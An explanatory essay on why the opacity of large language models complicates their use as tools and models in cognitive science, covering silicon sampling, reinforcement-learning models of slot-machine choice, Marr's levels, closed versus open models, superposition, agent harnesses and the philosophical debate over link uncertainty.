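# The opacity of large language models as an obstacle to using them in the science of cognition

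## How are language models used to study the mind, and why are they called black boxes?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text before it. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. Cognitive scientists, who study how people perceive, learn, reason and use language, give LLMs the tests they give to people and collect LLM answers instead of recruiting volunteers. Some also propose LLMs as models of how human thinking works. Critics object that an LLM is a black box. Anyone can see the input and output, but the steps in between are arithmetic on billions of numbers that nobody chose by hand and nobody can interpret as parts of a mind.

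### From text to a prediction

An LLM first splits its input into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into the vectors of later ones. The vector for "bat" may at first fit both the animal and the piece of sports equipment, but if "baseball" appeared earlier in the text, the attention layers can remove the animal part. After the last layer, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the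 computation again, repeating this hundreds or thousands of times for a long answer.

An LLM computes with two kinds of numbers, called parameters and activations. Training sets the parameters. The network predicts the next token in an enormous collection of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the tokens that actually came next a little more probable. Developers usually then fine-tune the LLM, training it further on a narrower body of data so that it follows instructions and gives answers that human raters prefer. Activations are the numbers that the network computes while it processes a particular input, such as the changing vector for "bat". They are new each time, whereas the parameters stay the same from one conversation to the next.

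Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, define an LLM-based agent as an LLM plus a harness, ordinary computer code that calls the LLM repeatedly. The harness writes the prompts, runs tools such as a web browser, stores notes and feeds the results back in. This complicates any claim about what "the model" can do, because an ability may belong to the combination. For example, in the cooperative card game Hanabi, LLMs that had failed to coordinate played reasonably well once designers added explicit steps for reasoning and checking. Van Duijn and colleagues also find that nearly all the evidence about agents' cognition comes from their behaviour rather than their internals.

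### One experiment, three inferences

Many people who read a description of a politically engaged woman called Linda judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This cannot be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call the error the conjunction fallacy. GPT-3, an LLM that OpenAI released in 2020, also makes this error, which raises the question of what researchers can learn from the result.

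Ong (2024), in *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling*, points out that a single experiment on an LLM can be used to draw three different inferences, depending on what the researcher wants to know. A researcher studying the LLM itself, which Ong calls GPT-ology, would conclude that GPT-3 commits the conjunction fallacy. A researcher using the LLM as a substitute for human participants, a practice known as silicon sampling, would conclude that people in the same situation would probably commit the fallacy. A researcher treating the LLM as a computational model of human cognition would conclude that learning from text is enough to produce the fallacy, without any special reasoning machinery.

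Each of these inferences can fail in a different way. The Linda problem is famous, so it may have been in GPT-3's training data, and GPT-3 may simply have reproduced the usual answer. A silicon sample may reflect stereotypes of a group rather than the group's real behaviour, and it is unclear whether an LLM's answers resemble draws from a population of individuals or something closer to an average of everyone. Ong notes that when LLMs are used as computational models, success supports a stronger conclusion than failure. If an LLM trained only on text acquires an ability, then text was sufficient for it, but very little follows from a failure, because next year's LLM may succeed.

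Opacity is a bigger problem for some of these three uses than for others. In GPT-ology, researchers study the LLM itself, and they do so because it is opaque. Researchers who use an LLM as a silicon sample can make some progress by checking its answers against those of real people. Those who offer an LLM as a computational model of cognition make a stronger claim, that something inside the LLM helps explain something inside people, and the dispute about opacity is mainly about this claim.

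Language models have an advantage over most earlier models of cognition, which required researchers to first translate a sentence or picture into a few hand-coded symbols. Frank and Goodman (2025), in *Cognitive modeling using artificial intelligence*, stress that current AI models can work on much the same stimuli as people do. They recommend training such models on a human-sized amount of data and then probing them with careful experiments. Researchers can use LLMs this way without claiming that they copy the whole mind. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, take a middle position on which LLMs may contain partial models of human cognition in some domains.

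Researchers use LLMs to study how people read, for example. Readers slow down at words they did not expect. An LLM assigns every word a probability, and the negative logarithm of that probability, called surprisal, measures how unexpected the word is. A word with probability one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with probability one eighth has a surprisal of 3 bits. Researchers then adopt a linking hypothesis, a stated rule that maps something in the model onto something in people. Here the rule is that higher surprisal means longer reading time. This method works well enough to have become a standard tool. However, Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, report that as LLMs have become better at predicting the next word, they have become worse at accounting for how people read. They argue that this is because the newer LLMs predict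 far better than any human reader, thanks to vast training data and superior memory.

### What an ordinary cognitive model looks like

For comparison, consider a model of the kind psychologists have used for decades. A volunteer faces two slot machines, A and B, and plays one of them on each trial. A play pays 1 or 0. One machine pays more often than the other, and the volunteer has to find out which by trying. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, use this task to teach modelling, and one of their models has just two equations. In the first, Q is the value that the volunteer currently expects from a machine. After each play, the Q of the chosen machine changes:

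Q becomes Q + a(r − Q)

Here r is the payout that has just arrived, so r − Q is the size of the surprise. The learning rate a, a number between 0 and 1, fixes how far the surprise moves the expectation. The other equation turns the two values into a choice:

probability of choosing A = 1/(1 + exp(−b(QA − QB)))

The number b, which modellers call the inverse temperature, sets how strictly choices follow the values. If b is 0, the volunteer chooses between the machines at random, with equal probability. As b grows, the volunteer picks the machine with the higher value more reliably.

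For example, suppose both values start at 0.5, with a = 0.3 and b = 5. The volunteer plays A and wins 1. The surprise is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so QA rises by 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 to 0.65, while QB stays at 0.5. The probability of choosing A next is 1/(1 + exp(−5 × 0.15)), or about 0.68. If the volunteer had won nothing, QA would have dropped to 0.35 and the probability to about 0.32.

Every part of this model has a psychological interpretation. A low a describes someone who revises expectations slowly, and a low b describes someone who explores or makes mistakes. Researchers can estimate both numbers from a person's choices and test whether an illness or a drug changes them. They can also test whether the model is wrong by comparing it with rivals. Wilson and Collins compare it with one in which people tend to repeat their recent choices, whether or not those were rewarded. After one unrewarded play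 of A, the value model gives a 0.32 chance of choosing A again, whereas the repetition model gives a chance above one half, so unrewarded trials can distinguish the two.

A readable model is a clear hypothesis, but its labels may still be wrong. Pike, Board and colleagues (2026), in *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, gave 548 people five decision tasks and fitted models of this family to each. When 115 of them repeated the tasks two weeks later, their parameters were much the same. But a person's learning rate in one task generally did not correlate with their learning rate in another, so "learning rate" may be one name for several things.

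A researcher can give the same slot machine task to an LLM by describing it in words, listing the plays and payouts so far, and looking up the probabilities that the LLM assigns to the tokens "A" and "B". The LLM might also give A a probability of 0.68, but no single parameter serves as its learning rate, and the parameters that produced the answer are also used to write sonnets and answer questions about tax law. Something equivalent to a learning rate might exist as a pattern spread over many activations, but establishing that would take a separate research project. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, make the general point that the layers and activation patterns of these networks do not map cleanly onto constructs such as working memory or analogical mapping. Psychologists complained about the obscurity of neural networks long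 before LLMs, but Lin (2025), in *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators*, argues that the problem is now different in kind. The older networks were small and built by hand to express a theory, whereas LLMs learn from uncontrolled internet text and acquire abilities that nobody designed.

### Models of behaviour and models of cognition

A model of behaviour only has to give the outputs that people give. A model of cognition is also meant to have parts that stand for processes or quantities in the person. In the slot machine example, people who learn and choose differently can still be equally likely to make the same choice. Suppose a second volunteer has a = 0.75 and b = 2, and so learns fast but chooses loosely. After one win on A, this person's QA is 0.875 and the chance of playing A again is 0.68, the same as for the slow learner who chooses strictly. After a second win on A,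 the chance is about 0.78 for the slow learner and 0.72 for the fast one, but someone who had only the first result could not have told which learner produced it.

Many results in LLM research resemble that first trial. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, distinguishes predicting a decision, producing a plausible rationale for it, and explaining it. Accuracy on new choices is evidence of prediction. To earn credit for explanation, Wang argues, a researcher must specify what is to be explained (such as loss aversion, or attention to one feature of a gamble) and produce evidence that a system that only predicts and narrates would fail to match. That demand seems fair, and it applies to the two-equation model too. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) describes how some psychologists have shifted from explanatory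 models to predictive ones. The best-known product of that shift is Centaur, an LLM fine-tuned on data from 160 psychology experiments.

### Marr's levels

The neuroscientist David Marr provided terms for describing what is missing. In his 1982 book *Vision*, he held that fully understanding any information-processing system requires answers at three levels, which he illustrated with a cash register. The computational level covers what the register computes and why. It does addition, which suits shopping partly because the order in which items are rung up should not affect the bill. The algorithmic level covers the procedure. *Marr's Levels of Analysis*, a set of course notes from the University of Edinburgh, gives the example of adding the rightmost digits first and carrying when the sum exceeds 9. The implementation level covers the physical parts, such as wires and transistors, or gears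 in an older register. Two registers can print identical receipts while using different procedures, a simple case of what philosophers call multiple realisability.

The slot-machine model is a proposal at the algorithmic level. LLMs are strange because so much is known above and below that level. Keller and Eisenmann observe that engineers understand the hardware, can write out the matrix multiplications that turn input into output, and chose the training objective. It is much harder to establish what procedure the trained network follows. Researchers have worked out parts of it for some narrow tasks, but they are far from explaining everything an LLM can do. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Using the Tools of Cognitive Science to Understand Large Language Models*, count the network's weights and units, rather than the chips, as its implementation. On that reading, anyone who downloads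 an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, has its complete implementation but may have no idea what its algorithm is.

Knowledge of the computational level is still useful by itself. LLMs are trained to predict text, so one might expect them to do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text, even in a task where that should be irrelevant. Ku and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. Researchers predicted this kind of error from the training objective, without examining the network's internals. Later LLMs trained to reason step by step do much better on such tasks, but according to van Duijn and colleagues their accuracy still varies with how probable the answer is as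 text.

### The charge and the reply

Flórez Sánchez (2025), in *LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research*, sums up the objection to LLMs' opacity in the phrase "nothing can be explained by an unexplained model". If a scientist accounts for a human choice by pointing to an LLM that makes the same choice, the LLM's choice still needs explaining. Rakover (2022), in *How Can Behavior Be Understood if Its Explanation is Not Comprehended?*, raises the same worry about cognitive psychology as a whole, which rests on an analogy between minds and computer programs and so needs programs that psychologists can understand.

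The best short reply is that scientists need good grounds for trusting what a model implies about people, and they can get those grounds by testing the model against people, without tracing every step inside it. One version of this view, which philosophers call reliabilism, holds that an opaque simulation is justified if its record shows that it is very likely to work properly. Flórez Sánchez also sets out the obvious objection that a flawed procedure can produce correct results. If an LLM had a long record of correctly predicting volunteers' choices on slot machines, researchers would be justified in trusting its forecast for the next volunteer, but they still wouldn't know whether that volunteer learns slowly or chooses somewhat randomly. Defenders of LLMs can answer that better experiments reduce this uncertainty. A researcher can change the payouts halfway through, or reword the task,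 and see whether the LLM and the volunteers shift in the same way. How much such tests can show without examining the LLM's internals depends in part on which of its workings are hidden.

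## What exactly is hidden in a language model or an agent built on one?

Philosophers of science usually start from a definition of opacity that Paul Humphreys wrote for computer simulations in 2009. According to *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart, 2021), the definition counts a process as opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", meaning the parts that matter for knowledge of the process. The process is essentially opaque if human nature prevents the person from knowing them all. Opacity is therefore always relative to somebody. An LLM may be more opaque to a psychologist who uses it through a chat account than to the engineers who trained it.

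Beisbart objects that Humphreys never settles which elements are relevant, and the objection applies to LLMs. An LLM can be described as taking a single step, from a text to a list of probabilities, which leaves little to miss. It can also be described as performing billions of multiplications, hardly any of which seems worth knowing about individually. A psychologist would be interested in steps between these two levels of detail, such as working out which slot machine has paid out more often, but nobody can list those steps in advance. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition suits LLMs better because it allows for degrees and requires understanding as well as a complete record.

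### Three kinds of opacity

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel (2020) distinguishes three kinds of knowledge a user may have about a program. Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm the program follows. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular run, including the hardware and input data used.

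An LLM can be opaque in all three ways. Suppose that it plays the slot machine task and picks machine A. It is functionally opaque if the researcher cannot tell whether it computed a running value for each machine, counted the wins, or repeated the last choice that paid. Creel notes that machine learning involves two algorithms, the one that does the training and the one that the training produces. Textbooks describe the training algorithm for LLMs, but psychologists want to know the algorithm it produces. Even if experiments show that the LLM counts wins, it is still structurally opaque if nobody knows which layers do the counting or how attention gathers the payouts from different parts of the prompt.

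Run opacity is more mundane. The LLM picks A on Monday and B on Tuesday from the same prompt, and the researcher cannot tell whether the cause was random sampling, a new version of the model or a server that rounds numbers differently. In Creel's example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the detector electronics of balloon-borne telescopes and corrupt the data, which no one could discover by reading the program.

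One kind of transparency can exist without the others. Someone who runs an open-weight LLM on a laptop, for example, can get run transparency without functional transparency. Creel also argues that one kind can be enough for a given purpose. A researcher who uses an LLM as a silicon sample mostly needs to know what was run, so that others can repeat it, while a researcher who offers the LLM as a model of human thought needs to know the algorithm.

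Creel sets aside opacity that exists because a company or government is concealing something, but that would exclude much of the opacity of LLMs. *The Motivation and Methods for Machine Psychology* (Yax and Palminteri, 2026) attributes the opacity of LLMs to their scale and to developers rarely disclosing how they trained them. A developer could end the secrecy by publishing how it trained its model, but this would do much less to reduce the opacity that comes from scale.

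### What secrecy does to an experiment

A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through its maker's servers. The user sends text, and the company processes it by a hidden procedure and sends text back. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) examines how this affects research.

The most direct loss is the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words. Researchers can use these to test whether an LLM's predictions are consistent with basic physics. In one test that Michaelov and colleagues describe, Marissa has forgotten her pillow on a camping trip and fills an old sweater with something instead. The researcher checks whether the LLM gives "leaves", which is unusual but would work, a higher probability than "water", which would not. Researchers cannot make that comparison if a closed model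 returns only its most probable continuation. Asking the model which word is more sensible tests how well it answers questions about language, which is a different test and tends to favour larger and more heavily fine-tuned models. Some companies provide a few probabilities, but Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and its contemporary Jurassic-1 that gives them for any word the researcher chooses. In the slot machine task, the researcher could ask the same question 100 times and count the answers, but if the true probability of A were 0.68, the estimate would typically be off by about 0.05, enough to obscure many of the differences that modellers care about.

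Undisclosed training data makes it hard to check for contamination, the presence of test items, or something very like them, in the training text. Psychologists use stories to test whether children understand other people's beliefs. In one such story, someone moves an object while its owner is away. Keller and Eisenmann recount that one research team gave GPT-4 a collection of these tests from earlier publications and found that it did as well as people. Critics replied that the collection had probably been in GPT-4's training data. Another team wrote new items from scratch, and GPT-4 scored about 10 percentage points below people on every task. The drop suggests contamination, though the new items may also be harder.

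Researchers can also check for memorisation by altering test items. In one classic story, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so expects chocolate. When a psychologist made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 often still answered as if the person were fooled. These errors suggest memorisation, but a later team found that many such errors disappeared when the story stated that a person can see through a transparent bag. Without the training data, researchers can only argue about how familiar the original story was to the model.

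Companies also change their models, sometimes without an announcement. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged whether numbers were prime. Scores differed by as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Neither of those GPT-3.5 versions is still available, so nobody can repeat the comparison. If a psychologist reports the name of a closed model and the date of the experiment, readers can tell when not to expect the same result, but this information doesn't enable them to reproduce it. McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026), in *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, recommend that psychologists prefer open models and standardise what they report. *A Reporting Checklist for Large Language Models in Behavioural Science*, by Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues (more than 70 authors in all), offers a checklist for doing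 so.

The last secret is what a company did to a model after the initial training on text. Ong observes that GPT models asked for a sad first-person story tended to add a happy ending or a moral. They may have picked that up from the text or from human raters who preferred cheerful stories. The difference matters to anyone who infers from an LLM's success that text alone can produce an ability. That inference fails if the company also paid people to write thousands of examples of the ability, and an outsider may never find out whether it did.

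Closed models still have legitimate uses in research. Michaelov and colleagues accept them for showing that some system can do a task at all, and for studying how people respond to the products they actually use. For example, an experiment on whether a popular chatbot changes its users' opinions should use that chatbot. But most claims about why a model behaves as it does require more access than closed models allow.

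### How open are the open models?

Frank (2023), in *Openly accessible LLMs can help us to understand human cognition*, argued that LLMs could become a valuable model system for studying how language and reasoning emerge, if they were openly accessible. Biologists already use fruit flies as a model system. A laboratory can breed its own flies, alter them, and send them to another laboratory that doubts the result.

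The long-standing objection that open models are not good enough is now weak. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed ones had already reached. On 3 December 2026, Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, a gap of about three months that matters for few questions about human cognition.

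Open weights solve several of the problems above, because a researcher can keep a copy of the model that never changes, read off the probability of any word, and record the activations. Open weights do little about contamination or the history of training. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of its training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 developers on what they disclose, and the average was 41 out of 100, down 17 points from a year earlier. Developers of open-weight models scored higher on average than the others, but DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose models anyone can download, scored only 32 and 26.

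A few developers publish nearly everything. The European Open Source AI Index contrasts Meta's Llama, which is open in little except its weights, with OLMo, from the research institute AllenAI. Artificial Analysis (2025) reports that the release of OLMo 3 included its data, its software and full details of how AllenAI trained it to reason. With a model like this, a researcher can search the training text for a test item instead of guessing whether it was there. But *Instella* (2025), which introduced a fully open family of models with 3 billion parameters, acknowledged that earlier fully open models of that size had performed considerably worse than the best open-weight ones. For many psychological questions, openness is worth the weaker performance, since a model of human cognition does not need to excel at programming.

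### Why having all the parameters is not enough

A researcher who has the parameters, the data and the training code could in principle follow a prediction by hand. An LLM with 1 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, needs roughly one multiplication per parameter for each token. At one multiplication per second, a single token would take about 32 years. The researcher would then have a long list of correct calculations but no explanation of what they were for. Creel makes this point against Humphreys, who suggested that a computation would become transparent if it were slowed down enough for a person to examine each step. Even with a complete trace, the person may be unable to tell how the steps work together or how much each one contributed. Sullivan (2022), in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, agrees that documenting the path from input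 to output is often unhelpful.

One reason is that neural networks use distributed representations. In the two-equation model of the slot machine task, one number represents only the learning rate. In an LLM, a property of the input, such as whether the text is about baseball, usually corresponds to a pattern across many activations, and each activation belongs to many patterns. Researchers call such a pattern a feature and picture it as a direction. If a layer computes 4,000 activations for each token, its state at a given token is a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, and "baseball" may be one direction in that space.

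A space of 4,000 dimensions has room for only 4,000 directions at right angles to one another, and text has far more properties than that. A network can get around the limit by using directions that are not quite at right angles, so that it represents more features than it has dimensions. This is called superposition. The smallest useful example has three features in two dimensions. Place them 120 degrees apart, like the spokes of a three-spoked wheel:

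baseball = (1, 0)

tax = (−0.5, 0.87)

knitting = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network represents a text by adding up the directions of whatever features are active in it. To read a feature back, multiply the resulting point by that feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and add the products. If b, t and k are the strengths of the three features, then

reading for baseball = b − 0.5t − 0.5k

So the reading picks up −0.5 of each other active feature. The readings for the other two features work the same way.

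| Active features | Point in the space | Baseball reading | Tax reading | Knitting reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Baseball and tax | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only baseball is active, the interference is harmless, because the network can set negative readings to zero, a very common operation in neural networks, and recover exactly the right answer. If two features are active, both readings fall to half strength. A text about the sales tax on knitted baseball caps activates all three, and its point is the same as that of a text with none of them. The arrangement therefore works well only if the features rarely occur together. Elhage and colleagues showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that small networks learn this arrangement on their own. When features were common,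 the trained networks represented the most important ones and dropped the rest. When features were rare, the networks represented more features than they had dimensions, sometimes in regular shapes such as triangles and pentagons.

A researcher who has only the two activations cannot tell from them that there are three features rather than two, or which directions to read. The first activation has no single meaning, because it is 1 for baseball and −0.5 for both tax and knitting. A psychologist might find that it rises and falls with some measurement of human readers and conclude that the network and the readers both respond to baseball, when the readers were responding to tax. Large LLMs have thousands of activations per layer, and no list of their features exists to check against. Researchers have built tools that search for the directions, but downloading the parameters does not show whether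 those tools find the right ones.

### What agents add

An agent's harness may include its own prompts, a store of memories, a rule for retrieving them and several LLMs that pass messages to one another. Any of these can produce a result that a researcher credits to the LLM. Michaelov and colleagues call this the credit assignment problem. It arises even with ordinary chat assistants. Most of them add a hidden prompt from the company before the user's words, and some also search the web or filter the answer before the user sees it. If such a system does well at arithmetic, a calculator may be doing the sums instead of the LLM.

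The problem is easiest to see in generative social simulation, where researchers let many LLM-based agents interact and watch what the group does. The best-known early example, *Generative Agents* (Park et al., 2023), put 25 agents in a small simulated town. The harness stored each agent's experiences as sentences. When an agent had to act, the harness scored these sentences for recency, importance and relevance to the situation, and pasted the highest-scoring ones into the prompt. The researchers gave one agent the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party. Other agents passed on the news, and five of the twelve invited agents turned up.

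It is unclear why only five agents came to the party. The LLM may have absorbed from its training text that people often skip parties. Or the retrieval rule may have ranked the invitation below a memory of breakfast, so that it never reached the prompt. The first explanation might be relevant to how people behave, whereas the second is about a formula that Park and colleagues chose. They did show that the harness mattered, since human judges found the agents less believable when the researchers removed parts of it.

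Agents are in one respect easier to study than bare LLMs. If the designers publish the harness, anyone can read its code and its stored memories, which are in plain English. A researcher can change either the retrieval rule or the LLM while keeping the other fixed, and see which change alters the attendance. Some designers also model the harness on theories of human memory. However, each agent's output becomes part of another agent's input, so a small quirk of the LLM can spread through the whole town. And if the model is closed, the company's hidden components remain in every version of the experiment.

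Social scientists simulated groups long before LLMs, using agents that follow a few explicit rules. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, households move if too few of their neighbours are like them, and even mild preferences can produce sharply divided neighbourhoods. Critics have long called such agents unrealistic, but a reader can see which rule caused the pattern. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviews simulations that use LLMs as agents and concludes that LLMs may worsen the existing difficulties of agent-based modelling. Many of the studies tested only whether the behaviour seemed believable, and Larooij and Törnberg found even the most rigorous checks inadequate. Believability is especially weak evidence here because an LLM trained on millions of human stories will produce a believable account of a party in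 a simulated town, whether or not news and invitations spread there as they do in a real one.

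## Can a model that nobody understands help explain the mind?

In the 1980s some psychologists trained small neural networks on tasks such as forming the past tense of English verbs, and offered the networks as accounts of how people perform those tasks. Michael McCloskey objected in *Networks and Theories* (1991) that a network reproducing human behaviour is neither a theory of that behaviour nor a simulation of a theory, though it may help researchers develop a theory.

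A simulation, in this sense, runs a theory that has already been stated. A computer that runs the two equations for the slot machine task is simulating a theory, because a psychologist decided beforehand what each quantity means. But nobody decided how a network should form past tenses, and researchers could not easily say how it did so after training. McCloskey therefore wanted them to analyse a network well enough to tell what its performance depends on. Otherwise they may credit their hypothesis about the mind with a success that came from the learning algorithm or the number of units.

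Goldsmith (1998) cites a reply by the psychologist Mark Seidenberg, who distinguished descriptive theories, which organise the results of experiments, from explanatory theories, which derive those results from more general principles. A trained network may be a poor descriptive theory of verbs but still contribute to a good explanatory one, if a few principles about how networks learn account for verbs, reading and much else. This defence works only if those principles produce the results, so McCloskey's question about what the performance depends on still needs an answer.

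### Sullivan's argument

The best-known defence of opaque models is the philosopher Emily Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*. She argues that scientists can use a neural network to understand something in the world without understanding the network better than they do now, but that they need evidence connecting the network to the thing they want to understand. She calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty".

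She starts by noting that scientists already ignore many details of their models. Suppose a climate model has to compute factorials, such as 7! = 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 5,040. One program keeps a running product, which goes from 1 to 2, 6, 24 and so on. Another computes 7! as 7 × 6!, but must first compute 6! as 6 × 5!, and so on down. A climate scientist doesn't need to know which program the model uses, because the answer is the same and the difference has nothing to do with the climate.

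Sullivan then argues that which details matter depends on the question. In her version of Schelling's segregation model, a household moves if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own type. The model provides a how-possibly explanation, a mechanism that could produce segregation even if nobody wanted a segregated town. Explaining why a particular city is segregated takes a how-actually explanation, the mechanism that did produce it. For that, researchers need evidence that residents' preferences drive their moves. Some limited evidence of this kind appeared in the early 1990s, many years after Schelling published the model. It improved the explanation without adding to what anyone knew about how the simulation runs. Schelling first worked with coins on a checkerboard, and understanding the explanation doesn't require knowing where each coin went.

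Sullivan adds that neural networks are not complete black boxes. Engineers know how they trained and tested a network, and they have tools such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the network's answer. She grants that a complete black box would be a problem. Schelling's model would explain nothing about segregation if people knew only that mixed dots went in and clustered dots came out.

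Sullivan finally compares three medical and psychological networks that she considers equally opaque. The first identifies skin cancer from photographs of moles. Doctors already had extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so the network can add to their understanding. The second, Deep Patient, learned to predict 78 medical conditions from the records of about 700,000 patients. Its links to disease are less certain because it seems to have relied partly on doctors' earlier decisions to order tests. The third used dating-site photographs of two people to predict which one identified as gay. With five photographs of each person, it was right 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its makers took this as support for a theory that prenatal hormones influence both faces and sexual orientation. But the network also used grooming and poses, which prenatal hormones do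 not explain. Sullivan concludes that link uncertainty, rather than opacity, explains why the networks differ in how much understanding they provide.

The comparison supports her claim that links matter, but it cannot show that opacity doesn't matter. A gardener who gives three plants the same amount of water but different amounts of fertiliser may learn that fertiliser matters, but not whether water does.

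### Is the function known?

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart accept that links matter, but argue that scientists still need to understand their networks better. They begin with a program that computes factorials. A scientist who does not know how the program works still knows what it computes, because a short rule gives the right answer for every number.

A network that reads handwritten digits might take images of 28 by 28 pixels, each black or white. There are 2^784 such images, or about 10^236. The standard collection used to train and test these networks has labels for 70,000 images. There is no short rule for which digit, if any, each of the others shows, and nobody could go through them all. Nor is there a short description of the answers the network would give. So people know neither which function the network computes nor how it computes it. The same is true of LLMs on a larger scale. With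 a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible prompts of just 100 tokens.

The comparison with Schelling's model fails for a similar reason. Schelling chose the rule that makes households move, and anyone can reason about what would happen if households wanted 50% of their neighbours to be like them instead of 30%. A network learns its rules during training, and they involve too many parameters for anyone to reason about in this way. Saliency maps help only a little, because each map concerns a single image and some popular methods fail the basic test of producing a different map when researchers scramble the network's parameters.

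Räz and Beisbart conclude that Sullivan's claim is true only for a weak sense of "understanding". A network that nobody understands well can still predict accurately, suggest a possible mechanism or give researchers ideas to investigate. But researchers need to understand the network better if they want to use it to learn why something happens. Räz and Beisbart also doubt that Deep Patient offers even a how-possibly explanation of disease. It shows that a single network can predict many diseases, but it does not describe a possible cause of any of them. The same applies to LLMs such as Centaur that predict people's choices.

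The hardest cases for Sullivan are networks that give correct answers for the wrong reasons. *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, her reply to two other critics, discusses a network that accurately predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk. They were low-risk in the data, but only because of how hospitals treated them. A doctor who used the network to decide who needed treatment could have sent home the patients who needed it most.

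Sullivan sees this as a mismatch between the network and what doctors wanted to know, and so as a problem with the link. But somebody had to discover that the network treated asthma as a good sign, which is a fact about the network. Räz and Beisbart argue that knowledge of a model and knowledge of its link to the world cannot be cleanly separated, because learning how the model works is often a way of finding out whether the link is sound. This seems right, and Sullivan comes close to accepting it in her reply. She says that scientists must know the general goal of an algorithm, such as drawing a map of the subway, and that knowing which features a model relies on can help reduce link uncertainty. How much they need to know about the model depends on what they want to understand. She still holds that most of the work is external, such as comparing the model with other models and with the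 world.

Sullivan has also answered a different objection, that the parts of a neural network do not resemble parts of the world. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) raises the worry that if some weights mean nothing by themselves, a scientist cannot reason from the structure of the network to the structure of its target. In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan replies that scientists already learn from toy models, which are drastically simplified and look very little like what they represent. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, challenges her account and treats machine-learning models as phenomenological models, which capture patterns in observations without describing what produces them. Most LLMs fit this description better than they fit that of a toy model. Schelling left out nearly everything about cities to isolate one possible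 cause, but nobody chose a possible cause of human behaviour for an LLM to isolate.

### When the procedure is what needs explaining

Sullivan's paper sets aside models of the brain in a footnote, and her argument is weaker for those models. Suppose two people, rather than computers, are working out 7! in their heads. One keeps a running product and has to remember only that product and the next number. The other starts from 7 and puts off each multiplication, which means remembering a growing list of unfinished ones. They would find the task difficult for different reasons, and if interrupted halfway through, only the first would have a partial product to report. A psychologist of mental arithmetic wants to know about this difference in method, though a climate scientist could ignore it.

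Writing about neural networks in general, Faries and Raja argue in *Black Boxes and Theory Deserts* that a company using a network to find likely customers may not care how it works, but in cognitive science, how the network arrives at its answer is part of what researchers are trying to explain. In Marr's terms, opacity is the biggest problem at the algorithmic level.

A possible response is to match the network with the brain. Some researchers pair certain operations in the successive layers of image-recognition networks with types of cells in the visual cortex. Faries and Raja object that researchers choose these pairings from what they already know about the brain. Nothing in the network gives them a reason to prefer one pairing over another, and exactly what the network combines at each step remains unknown. They think this is mostly because cognitive science lacks a theory suited to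 such networks, and they recommend borrowing one from ecological psychology, which studies the information an animal picks up as it moves around. With a better theory, researchers would know what to look for, but they would still have to find it in the network.

### Do language models explain language?

This dispute is sharpest over grammar. Noam Chomsky has long argued that children can learn language from so little evidence only because they are born with knowledge that limits which grammars they consider. In 2023 the psychologist Steven Piantadosi argued that LLMs refute this approach, because they learn grammar without one built in. He also argued that LLMs are theories of language.

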